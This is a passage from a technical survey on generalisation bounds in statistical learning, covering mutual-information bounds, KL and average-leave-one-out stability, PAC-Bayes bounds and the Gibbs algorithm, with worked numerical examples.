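An algorithm can satisfy one of two weakly equivalent definitions without satisfying the other. If a class is learnable with pure differential privacy, there is a prior under which a random rule fits any given sample of size $n$ perfectly with probability at least $1/q(n)$, for some polynomial $q$. They construct an algorithm that draws rules from this prior until one fits the sample $s$. Its output distribution has a divergence from the prior of at most $\ln q(n)$, so it easily satisfies their KL-stability. But a rule that fits $s$ may misclassify the record that differs in a neighbouring sample $s'$. The divergence between the output distributions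 on $s$ and $s'$ is then infinite, so the algorithm is not $\kappa$-KL stable for any $\kappa$.

It also matters whether a single algorithm must work for every data distribution. A threshold rule predicts 1 for numbers above a cut-off and 0 below it. No differentially private algorithm can learn thresholds on the real line. Yet *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) shows that for thresholds, and for any other class of finite VC dimension (a standard measure of a class's richness), each data distribution has an accurate learning algorithm whose mutual information grows only logarithmically in the sample size. The results are compatible because this low-information algorithm may depend on the distribution, while the equivalence above requires one algorithm for all distributions.

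### Making the choice

For a single analysis with a known loss, any of the measures will do, and the easiest to calculate is usually the best. If the analyst will ask repeated questions, uniform stability, erasure mutual information and on-average KL-privacy are unsuitable unless the analyst can control the conditional distributions in some other way. Among the measures that compose, the choice depends mainly on whether the analyst needs protection for each record, a strong tail bound, or as little noise as possible.

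| Measure | What changes in the sample | Worst case or average | Depends on the population? | Composes adaptively? | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform stability, $\beta$ | One record removed | Worst case over samples, records and test points | No | No | One analysis by a deterministic algorithm with a fixed loss |
| Total-variation stability, $\eta$ | One record replaced | Worst case over pairs and events | No | Yes, $\eta$ adds | Few steps, or KL divergence is infinite |
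| KL stability, $\kappa$ | One record replaced | Worst case over pairs, average over outputs | No | Yes, $\kappa$ adds | Many questions answered with normal noise of fixed size |
| Max-KL stability, $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ | One record replaced | Worst case over pairs and events | No | Yes, $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $\sqrt k$ | Privacy, or a strong bound on tail probabilities |
| ALKL stability, $\varepsilon$ | One record removed | Worst case over samples, average over records and outputs | No | Yes, $\varepsilon$ adds | Many questions with noise fitted to the data, no privacy needed |
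| MI stability, $\varepsilon$ | One record redrawn given the others | Worst case over distributions of the sample, average over records and outputs | No, covers all distributions | Yes, $\varepsilon$ adds | Many steps, when no convenient leave-one-out comparison exists |
| Erasure mutual information | One record redrawn from the population | Average over samples and outputs, summed over records | Yes | Not in general | One analysis on a well-understood population |
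| On-average KL-privacy, $\varepsilon$ | One record replaced by a fresh draw | Average over samples, replacements and outputs | Yes | No | One analysis by an algorithm that samples from a Gibbs distribution |

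## Bounding the expected error by mutual information

Several of the conditions above, including KL stability and ALKL stability, limit $I(S;W)$, the information the output carries about the sample. Xu and Raginsky showed how to turn a limit on $I(S;W)$ into a limit on the expected gap. If the loss $\ell(w,Z)$ is $\sigma$-subgaussian for every output $w$, then

$$|\mathrm{gen}|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 I(S;W)}{n}}.$$

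The proof compares the actual pair $(S,W)$ with an imaginary pair in which sample and output are independent. The gap is easy to control there, and the mutual information limits how far the actual case can differ. Hellström and colleagues note that most information-theoretic generalisation bounds combine these two steps.

### The Donsker–Varadhan formula

Let $P$ and $Q$ be distributions on the same space, and let $f$ be a real function for which $\mathbb{E}_Q e^{f}$ is finite. Then

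$$\mathbb{E}_P f\le D(P\|Q)+\ln\mathbb{E}_Q e^{f}.$$

McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, proves this by writing $f$ as $\ln(P/Q)+\ln\big(e^{f}Q/P\big)$ and averaging both terms under $P$. The first average is $D(P\|Q)$. The second is at most $\ln\mathbb{E}_P(e^{f}Q/P)$, because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and this bound is at most $\ln\mathbb{E}_Q e^{f}$.

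Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, shows that the two sides differ by exactly $D(P\|Q_f)$, where $Q_f$ is $Q$ reweighted in proportion to $e^{f}$. They are therefore equal when $P=Q_f$. For example, if $Q$ is standard normal and $f(x)=\lambda x$, then $Q_f$ is normal with mean $\lambda$ and variance 1.

### The decoupling lemma

Let $X$ and $Y$ be dependent, and let $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$ be independent variables with the same separate distributions. The decoupling lemma of Xu and Raginsky is that if $f(\bar X,\bar Y)$ is $\sigma$-subgaussian, then

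$$\big|\mathbb{E}f(X,Y)-\mathbb{E}f(\bar X,\bar Y)\big|\le\sqrt{2\sigma^2 I(X;Y)}.$$

To prove it, call the difference inside the bars $\Delta$. Apply the Donsker–Varadhan formula to $\lambda f$, with the joint distribution as $P$ and the product distribution as $Q$. The divergence is then $I(X;Y)$, and the subgaussian condition limits the logarithm, so for every real $\lambda$

$$\lambda\Delta\le I(X;Y)+\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

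For positive $\lambda$, dividing by $\lambda$ gives $\Delta\le I(X;Y)/\lambda+\lambda\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2I(X;Y)}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2I(X;Y)}$. Negative values of $\lambda$ give the same bound for $-\Delta$.

For $X=S$ and $Y=W$, Xu and Raginsky take $f$ to be the sample risk $L_s(w)$. They argue that it is $\sigma/\sqrt n$-subgaussian for each fixed $w$, and wrongly conclude that the same holds when $w$ is random. Suppose half of the outputs have loss 0 on every record, the other half have loss 1 on every record, and the algorithm is equally likely to return either kind. For each fixed $w$ the sample risk is constant, but for a random $w$ it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, however large $n$ is.

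Hellström and colleagues avoid the problem by using the gap itself, $g(s,w)=L_\mu(w)-L_s(w)$, which has mean zero for every $w$. The records are independent, so for each fixed $w$

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda g(\bar S,w)}=\prod_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\,e^{(\lambda/n)(L_\mu(w)-\ell(w,\bar Z_i))}\le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/(2n)}.$$

The limit is the same for every $w$, so it survives averaging over $\bar W$. Thus $g(\bar S,\bar W)$ has mean zero and is $\sigma/\sqrt n$-subgaussian, and the lemma gives the theorem exactly as Xu and Raginsky state it. For a loss between 0 and 1, $\sigma=1/2$ and

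$$|\mathrm{gen}|\le\sqrt{\frac{I(S;W)}{2n}}.$$

In the earlier example with two random predictors and four records, $I(S;W)$ was 0.504 nats. The bound is 0.251, and the true expected gap is 0.137.

The bound is vacuous once the output contains two nats of information per record, and it tends to zero only if $I(S;W)$ grows more slowly than $n$. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026) still treats it as the standard bound, which later authors tightened by working with one record at a time.

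### What Russo and Zou had proved

Russo and Zou had already proved a bound of this form for a finite number of candidates. An analyst has $m$ estimates $\phi=(\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m)$ with true values $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_m$, and reports the one with index $T$. If every $\phi_i-\mu_i$ is $\sigma$-subgaussian, then

$$|\mathbb{E}(\phi_T-\mu_T)|\le\sigma\sqrt{2I(T;\phi)}.$$

In a learning problem, the estimates are the sample risks of the $m$ possible outputs, and $T$ is the output. The records do not have to be independent, as long as the analyst knows the scale $\sigma$ of the estimates.

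$I(T;\phi)$ measures the selection's dependence on the estimates alone, rather than on the whole sample, so it can be much smaller than $I(S;W)$. Suppose a researcher measures many biological markers and reports the mean of the one with the largest sample variance. For independent normal measurements, sample means are independent of sample variances, so the selection $T$ is independent of the sample means $\phi$. Therefore $I(T;\phi)=0$, and the reported mean is unbiased. But the sample determines $T$, so if the $m$ markers all have the same distribution, each is equally likely to be selected and $I(S;T)=\ln m$.

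Even $I(T;\phi)$ can be too pessimistic. Russo and Zou describe a rule that uses the value of $\phi_1$ to decide which of the other $m-1$ estimates to report. If these choices are equally likely, the information is $\ln(m-1)$, but there is no bias when the other estimates are independent of $\phi_1$. Their proof also gives a tighter quantity, which counts only how much the selection of an estimate changes the distribution of that same estimate:

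$$\sum_{i=1}^m\Pr(T=i)\,D(P_{\phi_i|T=i}\|P_{\phi_i})\le I(T;\phi).$$

The decoupling lemma does not require enumerating the outputs, so Xu and Raginsky's version also covers uncountable output sets, such as the set of all real-valued weight vectors. They also focused on $I(S;W)$, which is larger than the information about the sample risks but usually much easier to calculate.

Their other improvement concerns the expected absolute gap. Let $R$ be $+1$ when the gap is positive and $-1$ otherwise, and treat $(W,R)$ as the output. Since $R$ has only two values, it adds at most $\ln2$ nats. Applying the decoupling lemma to $r\,g(s,w)$ gives

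$$\mathbb{E}|L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\big(I(S;W)+\ln2\big)}.$$

Russo and Zou had bounded the same quantity by $\sigma/\sqrt n+36\sqrt{2\sigma^2I/n}$, where $I$ is the information about the sample risks. For a 0-or-1 loss, 10,000 records and 6.9 nats, the newer bound is 0.0195 and the older one is 0.67. The older bound is smaller only when the information is below about 0.00001 nats. Neither bound tends to zero as the information does, because a sample average differs from the population average even when nothing is selected.

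Later papers use different versions of Russo and Zou's result. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) proves and uses what it calls a "corrected" version, which it describes as incomparable with the original.

### The same technique in PAC-Bayes theory

PAC-Bayes bounds depend on the divergence of the output distribution $M(S)$ from a prior $Q$. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the classical bounds hold with high probability over the sample. Grünwald and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, use "MAC-Bayes" for versions that bound the average. McAllester gives one such version for losses between 0 and 1. For any fixed $\lambda>1/2$,

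$$\mathbb{E}L_\mu(W)\le\frac{1}{1-\frac{1}{2\lambda}}\Big(\mathbb{E}L_S(W)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_S D(M(S)\|Q)\Big).$$

The proof uses the Donsker–Varadhan formula in the same way. If $Q$ is the pooled output distribution $P_W$, the average divergence is $I(S;W)$. McAllester states this special case and credits John Langford with observing that $P_W$ is the best prior, but describes the divergence only as a measure of how much the output distribution varies. Feldman and Steinke point out that it is exactly the mutual information. In their view, Russo and Zou, and Xu and Raginsky, used the same technique but overlooked this connection.

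The identification with mutual information was in fact older than any of these papers. Catoni made it explicitly in 2007, and also proved a bound for classification errors which implies

$$\mathbb{E}L_\mu(W)\le\mathbb{E}L_S(W)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_SD(M(S)\|Q)}{2n}}.$$

With $Q=P_W$, this is Xu and Raginsky's bound for a 0-or-1 loss, in the direction that matters most for overfitting. Their theorem also covers the other direction and every subgaussian loss. Bounds for general losses were not entirely new either, since Hellström and colleagues credit Zhang with bounds from 2006. But the 2016 and 2017 papers made it much easier to see how information-theoretic tools, such as the chain rule, apply to the problem.

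The PAC-Bayes versions can be considerably tighter when the sample error is small. Catoni gives an example with $n=1000$, a sample error of 0.2 and an average divergence of 10 nats. The square-root bound on the population error is then 0.271, while Catoni's full bound is 0.262. If the sample error is zero, McAllester's bound with $\lambda=1$ is $2I(S;W)/n$, which is 0.02 for 10 nats and 1,000 records, compared with 0.071 from the square-root bound.

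### Counting outputs: the best of a thousand coin-flippers

For an output with finitely or countably many values, the entropy $H(W)=\sum_w\Pr(W=w)\ln\frac{1}{\Pr(W=w)}$ measures how unpredictable it is. Mutual information equals $H(W)-H(W|S)$, where $H(W|S)$ is the average entropy that remains once the sample is known. Hence

$$I(S;W)\le H(W)\le\ln k$$

when there are $k$ possible outputs. This limit holds for every algorithm and every population.

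Suppose each record consists of 1,000 random bits and a label, all independent fair coin tosses. Classifier $j$ predicts that the label equals bit $j$, so every classifier has a population error of exactly 0.5. An analyst tests all 1,000 on 10,000 records and picks the one with the fewest errors. The information is at most $\ln1000\approx6.908$ nats, so the expected gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{6.908}{20{,}000}}\approx0.0186.$$

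The true gap is about 0.0162, because each sample error is close to normal with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the smallest of a thousand independent normal values lies on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean. The bound is about 15 per cent too large here, and about 8 per cent too large for a million normal estimates.

Part of the 15 per cent arises because picking one classifier also reveals that the other 999 made at least as many errors, which is irrelevant to the gap. Russo and Zou's tighter sum leaves out this information. It equals about 5.91 nats here and lowers the bound to 0.0172. The rest comes from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which would be exact if selection shifted the normal distribution without changing its spread. Selection also reduces the spread, since the smallest of a thousand errors varies much less than a typical one.

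The entropy can be far below $\ln k$ when the data contain a real signal. If one of the thousand classifiers has a population error of 0.45, any particular other classifier beats it only when the difference between their sample errors is about seven standard deviations from its expected value. The better classifier therefore has the lowest sample error almost every time. The entropy falls to about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ nats, and the bound to about $10^{-6}$. Russo and Zou observed this effect in simulations with 1,000 normal estimates, one of which had a positive true value. As that value rose from 1 to 4 standard deviations, the entropy, the bound and the actual bias all fell.

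They also proved a lower bound for an analyst who reports the largest of several independent normal estimates with variance 1 and any true values. The expected squared error is at least $H(T)/8-2.5$. This shows that the error grows with the entropy, but the constants are too weak for practical use because the bound is positive only when $H(T)$ exceeds 20 nats, which requires at least 485 million candidates.

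The counting argument also applies to models stored on a computer, because every weight has finite precision. A network with a million 16-bit weights has at most $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ settings, so the mutual information is at most 11.1 million nats. The resulting bound drops below 1 only with more than 5.5 million records.

For classifiers, counting distinct patterns of predictions is often better. If the inputs are fixed and only the labels are random, Russo and Zou show that a class of VC dimension $d$ allows at most $d\ln(en/d)$ nats of mutual information when $n\ge d$. For $d=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, this is 79 nats and the bound is 0.063. This bound applies to new labels at the same inputs.

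To cover new inputs, Xu and Raginsky analyse an algorithm that splits the sample in two. It keeps one classifier for each distinct pattern of predictions on the first $n_1$ records, then picks the one with the fewest errors on the other $n_2$. At most $(n_1+1)^d$ classifiers are kept, so the expected gap on the second part is at most $\sqrt{d\ln(n_1+1)/(2n_2)}$. With 5,000 records in each part, this bound is 0.092.

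### Rounding the output

When the outputs form a continuum, one can round them to a finite grid. Suppose $W$ lies in a $d$-dimensional space within distance $B$ of the origin. Xu and Raginsky use the fact that $(2B\sqrt{dn})^d$ grid points are enough to put one within distance $1/\sqrt n$ of every possible output. After rounding,

$$|\mathrm{gen}|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2d}{n}\ln\big(2B\sqrt{dn}\big)}.$$

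For ten dimensions, $B=1$, 10,000 records and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.057. It applies only to the rounded output, and extending it to the original output requires a limit on how much rounding changes the loss. If moving $w$ by a distance $r$ changes the loss by at most $\rho r$, rounding changes the population risk and the sample risk by at most $\rho/\sqrt n$ each, and the gap between them by at most $2\rho/\sqrt n$. With $\rho=1$, this adds 0.02 to the bound.

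*On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) applies both methods to sparse attention, in which a language model draws on only $M$ of $L$ positions in its text. The proof counts the possible sets of positions, which contribute at most $M\ln(eL/M)$ nats, and restricts the weights on those positions to a finite grid. Choosing 16 positions out of 1,024 contributes at most 82.5 nats, and the weights add more. The output in this theorem is one set of positions with one set of weights, so a network that computes a new set for every input would need a separate count of its own parameters.

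### Adding noise

Noise can limit the information even when the output has infinitely many values. Let $\tilde W$ be a number computed from the sample, with variance $a$, and let the algorithm release $W=\tilde W+N$, where $N$ is independent normal noise of variance $v$. Then

$$I(S;W)\le I(\tilde W;W)\le\tfrac12\ln\Big(1+\frac av\Big),$$

and the second inequality is an equality when $\tilde W$ is normal.

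In the earlier example, a sample mean over 1,000 records is released with noise of standard deviation 0.02. The sample mean of a function with values between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.00025, so the answer carries at most 0.243 nats of information about the records. The bound from $\kappa$-KL stability was $n\kappa=1.25$ nats. For any query chosen using only this answer, the expected gap is at most 0.011 by the direct calculation and at most 0.025 by stability. The smaller bound relies on the records being independent, so it may fail for later answers.

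One can also add noise to the sample risks before choosing the smallest. Xu and Raginsky call this noisy empirical risk minimisation. For a countable list of outputs $w_1,w_2,\dots$, they add exponential noise with mean $b_i$ to the sample risk of $w_i$ and show that

$$I(S;W)\le\sum_i\ln\Big(1+\frac{L_\mu(w_i)}{b_i}\Big).$$

The proof treats each noisy risk as a separate communication channel and adds the channels' capacities. Outputs early in the list get less noise, so the order should reflect the analyst's prior beliefs. With $b_i=i^{1.1}/n^{1/3}$ and losses between 0 and 1, the expected population risk exceeds the minimum by at most $(j^{1.1}+3)/n^{1/3}$, where $j$ is the position of the best output.

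Xu and Raginsky suggest that this method may help when the prior knowledge is good and the list is long, but the list has to be extremely long. With 10,000 records and the best output in first place, the noisy method's guarantee is 0.186, compared with 0.0186 for plain minimisation over 1,000 outputs. The noisy method's guarantee would be better only with about $10^{299}$ outputs. Its main advantage is that it gives a finite bound even for an infinite list.

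Xu and Raginsky also consider penalising the information directly, which leads to the Gibbs algorithm.

### Several stages on one sample

If $k$ algorithms run in turn on the same sample, and each can see the earlier outputs, data processing and the chain rule give

$$I(S;W_k)\le\sum_{j=1}^kI(S;W_j\mid W_1,\dots,W_{j-1}).$$

Bounds that assume independent records may not cover these conditional terms. A bound that counts possible outputs does, because an output with $k_j$ possible values carries at most $\ln k_j$ nats of information about the sample, whatever the sample's distribution. If an analyst chooses one of 10 model designs and then one of 1,000 settings for it, the two choices together carry at most $\ln10+\ln1000=9.21$ nats. With 10,000 records, the expected gap is then at most 0.0215.

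Russo and Zou propose treating the total as a budget. The analyst decides how much bias to tolerate, tracks the information used at each step, and stops when the budget runs out. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a tolerated bias of $\alpha$, the budget is $2n\alpha^2$ nats. With 10,000 records and $\alpha=0.02$, it is 8 nats, so the two-stage search above would exceed it.

### An average over an unknown population

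The theorem bounds an average over samples, which can be small even when the gap is large on rare samples. An algorithm with a gap of 1 on one sample in a hundred, and no gap on the rest, has an expected gap of only 0.01. Applying Markov's inequality to the bound on the expected absolute gap limits the probability of a large gap, but only weakly, so useful tail bounds need stronger arguments. For example, if the expected absolute gap is at most 0.0195, a gap larger than 0.1 has probability at most 0.195.

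The subgaussian condition also excludes losses with heavy tails. *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) replaces mutual information with other measures of dependence, suited to the tails of the estimates, and obtains nearly tight bounds in cases that Russo and Zou's framework does not cover. The paper concludes that mutual information is not fundamental to the problem. Hellström and colleagues similarly argue that mutual information appears in the theorem because of the inequality used to change distributions, and that other inequalities lead to other measures.

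The hardest practical problem is usually that $I(S;W)$ depends on the unknown population. In the coin-flip example, improving one classifier reduced the bound from 0.0186 to about 0.000001, but an analyst who does not know the true errors cannot claim the smaller figure. Russo and Zou estimated the information by resampling the data in simulations of least angle regression, a method that adds variables to a linear model one at a time. The estimated bound and the true bias both fell as the signal grew stronger. Such an estimate can show which analyses are risky, but it carries no guarantee, because the resampled data come from the same sample that may have misled the analyst. A guarantee needs an upper limit that holds for every population, such as $\ln k$ or the limit from added noise. Without such a limit, the information may be infinite, as when a deterministic algorithm computes a continuously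 distributed output from the sample.

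## Bounding the error from stability to one record

The worst-case stability conditions do not depend on the unknown population, so one can verify them from the algorithm alone. One can derive a bound on the expected gap from such a condition in two ways. Bassily and colleagues swap records one at a time and compare the output distributions by total variation. Feldman and Steinke show that stability limits $I(S;W)$ and then apply the mutual-information bound.

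### Swapping one record at a time

The expected gap is the expected loss on a fresh record minus the expected loss on a record in the sample. Averaging over positions gives a form of this identity that also covers algorithms sensitive to the order of their records:

$$\mathrm{gen}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big(\ell(W,Z')-\ell(W^{(i)},Z')\big),$$

where $W^{(i)}$ is again the output after the fresh record $Z'$ has replaced $Z_i$.

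Fix $S$ and $Z'$. Then $W$ and $W^{(i)}$ come from neighbouring samples, and the loss at $Z'$ is a function of the output alone. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the algorithm is total-variation stable with parameter $\eta$, the mean of this function changes by at most $\eta$. This limit applies to every term, so

$$|\mathrm{gen}|\le\eta\le\sqrt{\kappa/2},$$

where the second inequality is Pinsker's and applies to a $\kappa$-KL stable algorithm.

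Bassily and colleagues prove the error bound $e^\varepsilon-1+\delta$ for a statistical query chosen by an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-max-KL stable algorithm. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, this bound is 0.105. Converting to KL stability first, with $\kappa=\varepsilon^2/2$, lowers it to 0.05.

When errors are rare, an intermediate line of their proof is more useful than the final bound. They write the mean loss as an integral, over all thresholds $t$ between 0 and 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds $t$, and apply the stability condition at each threshold. The result is

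$$\mathbb{E}L_\mu(W)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}L_S(W)+\delta.$$

If the sample error averages 0.01, the population error averages at most 0.01105. Adding 0.05 to the sample error would give 0.06.

The swapping argument also works for queries that are not averages over records, such as the error of the best decision tree of a given size on the sample. Let $q$ be any function of the whole sample that changes by at most $\Delta$ when one record changes, and define its population value as its average over fresh samples. Bassily and colleagues turn $S$ into an independent fresh sample $S'$ by replacing its records one at a time, in order, which produces samples $S^0=S,S^1,\dots,S^n=S'$. The difference $q(S')-q(S)$ is then the sum of $n$ small differences $q(S^j)-q(S^{j-1})$.

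The algorithm chose $q$ by looking at $S$, which complicates the comparison. But the pairs $(S,S^j)$ and $(S^j,S)$ have the same distribution, so we can exchange their roles by choosing the query from $S^j$ and evaluating it on $S$. The comparison is now between queries chosen from the neighbours $S^j$ and $S^{j-1}$. From the value of $q$, we subtract its value with record $j$ set to a fixed reference. The difference lies in an interval of length $2\Delta$, so each step contributes at most $2\eta\Delta$ and the total is at most $2\eta\Delta n$.

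For a statistical query, $\Delta=1/n$, so the general bound is $2\eta$, twice the earlier one. The factor of two disappears if we subtract the smallest value that $q$ can take as record $j$ varies, instead of its value at a fixed reference, because the difference then lies in an interval of length $\Delta$. The bound becomes $\eta\Delta n$, which for a statistical query is $\eta$, the same as in the simpler argument.

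### From average stability to mutual information

Feldman and Steinke assume only $\varepsilon$-ALKL stability, which limits the average over records of $D(M(s)\|M_i(s_{-i}))$ for every sample $s$. They prove that if the records are independent,

$$I(S;W)\le n\varepsilon.$$

The proof has three steps. The first uses the fact that the pooled distribution minimises the average divergence, which was used earlier to show that ALKL stability implies MI stability. For two equally likely coins with heads probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the pooled distribution has heads probability 0.7, and the average divergence from it is 0.102. The average divergence from a fair coin is 0.184, and the difference, 0.082, is the divergence of the pooled distribution from the fair coin.

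In the proof, the pooled distribution is the average of $M(s)$ over the value of record $i$ with the other records fixed, and $M_i(s_{-i})$ replaces the fair coin. The erasure mutual information is therefore at most $n\varepsilon$.

Second, the chain rule splits $I(S;W)$ into one term per record. These terms condition only on the earlier records, whereas the first step conditions on all the others. The third step closes this gap, and it is the only one that needs independence. Given the first $i$ records, the distribution of $W$ is a mixture of the distributions $M(s)$ over the possible later records. Given only the first $i-1$, it is a mixture of the pooled distributions from the first step, again over the later records. Independence ensures that the two mixtures have the same weights, since $Z_i$ carries no information about the later records. KL divergence is convex, which means that the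 divergence between two mixtures with the same weights is at most the weighted average of the divergences between their parts. Therefore

$$I(W;Z_i\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{i-1})\le I(W;Z_i\mid Z_{-i}),$$

and adding these inequalities completes the proof.

### Why the sample size cancels

Substituting $n\varepsilon$ for $I(S;W)$ in the mutual-information bound gives

$$|\mathrm{gen}|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2n\varepsilon}{n}}=\sigma\sqrt{2\varepsilon},$$

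or $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ for a loss between 0 and 1. A $\kappa$-KL stable algorithm is also $\kappa$-ALKL stable, so its bound is $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$, exactly as in the swapping argument. The information argument thus reaches the same number from a weaker assumption.

In this argument $n$ cancels because each record can add at most $\varepsilon$ nats to the total information, while the information needed to distort the average by a given amount also grows in proportion to $n$. In the swapping argument, the gap is an average of $n$ terms, each at most $\eta$, so it is at most $\eta$ for any $n$.

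A larger sample still helps because it usually makes the algorithm more stable. For a sample mean released with normal noise of variance $v$, the bound is $1/(2n\sqrt v)$. If instead $\kappa$ stays at 0.02 however many records the algorithm receives, the bound stays at 0.1.

The two arguments agree because, with the other records fixed, swapping compares the pair $(W,Z_i)$ with the pair $(W,Z')$, whose members are independent. Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference in expected loss by $\sqrt{I/2}$, where $I$ is the information that $W$ carries about $Z_i$ given those records. The average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average, so averaging over samples and positions gives at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. The swapping argument therefore also works under ALKL stability if we use the first step of the information proof.

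The longer proof is still worth having, because a limit on the total $I(S;W)$ has other uses. It covers unbounded subgaussian losses, for which a small total variation does not ensure a small change in the mean. It also gives a bound on the expected absolute gap, which for a loss between 0 and 1 is

$$\mathbb{E}|L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\ln2}{2n}}.$$

Here $n$ does not cancel completely. For $\varepsilon=0.00125$ and 1,000 records, the bound is 0.031, compared with 0.025 for the expected gap. If the sample error is zero, McAllester's bound with $\lambda=1$ limits the expected population error to $2\varepsilon$, which is 0.0025 here.

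### Uniform and average stability compared

For the noisy sample mean, averaging over records halves the bound. Removing record $i$ shifts the mean of a function $\psi$ by $(\psi(z_i)-\bar\psi)/(n-1)$, where $\bar\psi$ is the sample mean. The average squared shift is the sample variance divided by $(n-1)^2$, and the variance of values between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4. So the ALKL constant is at most $1/(8v(n-1)^2)$, about a quarter of $\kappa$. With 1,000 records and noise of standard deviation 0.02, the bound falls from 0.025 to 0.0125.

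The difference is much larger when the output depends heavily on a few records. Suppose that each record is a number between 0 and 1, and the algorithm releases the first of 1,000 records with normal noise of variance 0.01. Replacing that record can move the mean of the output by 1, so

$$\kappa=\frac{1^2}{2\times0.01}=50.$$

The resulting bound, $\sqrt{50/2}=5$, is vacuous. Computing the total variation exactly instead of using Pinsker's inequality does not help. The two output distributions barely overlap, so that bound is almost 1.

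For ALKL stability, let the comparison algorithm $M_1$ release $1/2$ with the same noise, and let every other $M_i$ run the original algorithm, which never looks at record $i$. The first record is at most $1/2$ away from the centre of $M_1$, so its divergence is at most $0.25/0.02=12.5$. All the others are zero. Hence

$$\varepsilon=\frac{12.5}{1000}=0.0125,\qquad|\mathrm{gen}|\le\sqrt{\frac{0.0125}{2}}\approx0.079.$$

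The bound depends on the comparison algorithm. Padding the missing position with the record 0 would give a divergence of up to 50 and a bound of 0.158.

Yet the true expected gap is at most 0.001. The output is independent of records 2 to 1,000, so they contribute nothing to the gap. The first record contributes at most 1, divided by 1,000 because the loss is averaged over the sample. If the records are fair bits and the loss is 1 when the output is more than half a unit from the record and 0 otherwise, the gap is 0.0005.

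So the ALKL bound is informative but at least 79 times too large. Part of the excess comes from overestimating the information. A record between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4, so the output carries at most $\tfrac12\ln26\approx1.63$ nats about it, compared with the 12.5 that stability allows. Using 1.63 nats lowers the bound to 0.029. The rest of the excess comes from taking the square root after averaging. The same total information spread evenly over a thousand records could cause a much larger generalisation error, but the formula gives the same bound in both cases. Averaging total variation over the records instead gives a bound of 0.001, because the first record contributes at most 1 and the others contribute zero. This is better when the dependence is concentrated in a few records, but KL divergence is usually better when many small effects accumulate.

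### The Gibbs algorithm

The Gibbs algorithm shows how much the choice of argument can matter. Xu and Raginsky arrive at it by looking for an algorithm that minimises the sample risk plus a penalty on information,

$$\mathbb{E}L_S(W)+\frac1\gamma I(S;W),$$

where $\gamma>0$ sets the balance between fitting the sample and limiting the gap. This problem depends on the unknown population, so they replace $I(S;W)$ with the upper limit $\mathbb{E}\,D(M(S)\|Q)$ for a fixed distribution $Q$. The problem then separates into one minimisation for each sample. For a given $s$, the quantity to minimise exceeds a constant by exactly $1/\gamma$ times the divergence of $M(s)$ from the distribution

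$$P_{W|S=s}(w)=\frac{Q(w)\,e^{-\gamma L_s(w)}}{\mathbb{E}_{V\sim Q}\,e^{-\gamma L_s(V)}},$$

so this distribution is the solution. The name and the term "inverse temperature" for $\gamma$ come from statistical mechanics. At $\gamma=0$ the algorithm ignores the data and draws from $Q$. As $\gamma$ grows, it concentrates on the outputs with the lowest sample risk.

If the loss lies between 0 and 1, replacing one record changes $L_s(w)$ by at most $1/n$, so the numerator and the denominator each change by a factor of at most $e^{\gamma/n}$. The algorithm is therefore differentially private with $\varepsilon=2\gamma/n$ and $\delta=0$. For example, $\varepsilon=0.02$ when $\gamma=100$ and $n=10{,}000$.

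The crudest bound uses group privacy. Any sample can be changed into any other by replacing its $n$ records one at a time, and each replacement multiplies an output's probability by at most $e^{2\gamma/n}$. The total factor is at most $e^{2\gamma}$, so $I(S;W)\le2\gamma=200$ nats, and the expected gap is at most $\sqrt{\gamma/n}=0.1$.

Converting privacy to KL stability before adding up the records gives a much tighter bound. Since $\kappa\le\varepsilon^2/2=2\gamma^2/n^2$, the information is at most $2\gamma^2/n=2$ nats and the gap at most $\gamma/n=0.01$. Group privacy adds up the worst log ratio for each record, which is proportional to $\varepsilon$. KL divergence averages the log ratio over outputs, so positive and negative values largely cancel, leaving a term proportional to $\varepsilon^2$.

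Xu and Raginsky report a bound half as large, $\gamma/(2n)=0.005$, which Raginsky and four co-authors had proved in 2016 with Hoeffding's lemma. The lemma is the fact that a variable $X$ confined to an interval of length $r$ satisfies $\ln\mathbb{E}\,e^{X-\mathbb{E}X}\le r^2/8$. One way to derive the bound is to compare neighbours $s$ and $s'$ directly. The distribution $M(s')$ is $M(s)$ reweighted in proportion to $e^{g(w)}$, with $g(w)=\gamma\big(\ell(w,z_i)-\ell(w,z_i')\big)/n$. This gives

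$$D(M(s)\|M(s'))=\ln\mathbb{E}\,e^{g(W)}-\mathbb{E}\,g(W)\le\frac{\gamma^2}{2n^2},\qquad W\sim M(s),$$

because $g$ lies in an interval of length $2\gamma/n$. The privacy condition alone would allow the log ratio of probabilities to range over an interval twice as long. It ignores the fact that the change in the denominator is the same for every output.

ALKL stability halves the bound once more. Let $M_i$ be the Gibbs algorithm with the term for record $i$ deleted from the exponent. The reweighting function is now $\gamma\ell(w,z_i)/n$, which lies in an interval of length $\gamma/n$. Hoeffding's lemma gives an ALKL constant of $\gamma^2/(8n^2)$, and hence

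$$|\mathrm{gen}|\le\frac{\gamma}{4n}=0.0025.$$

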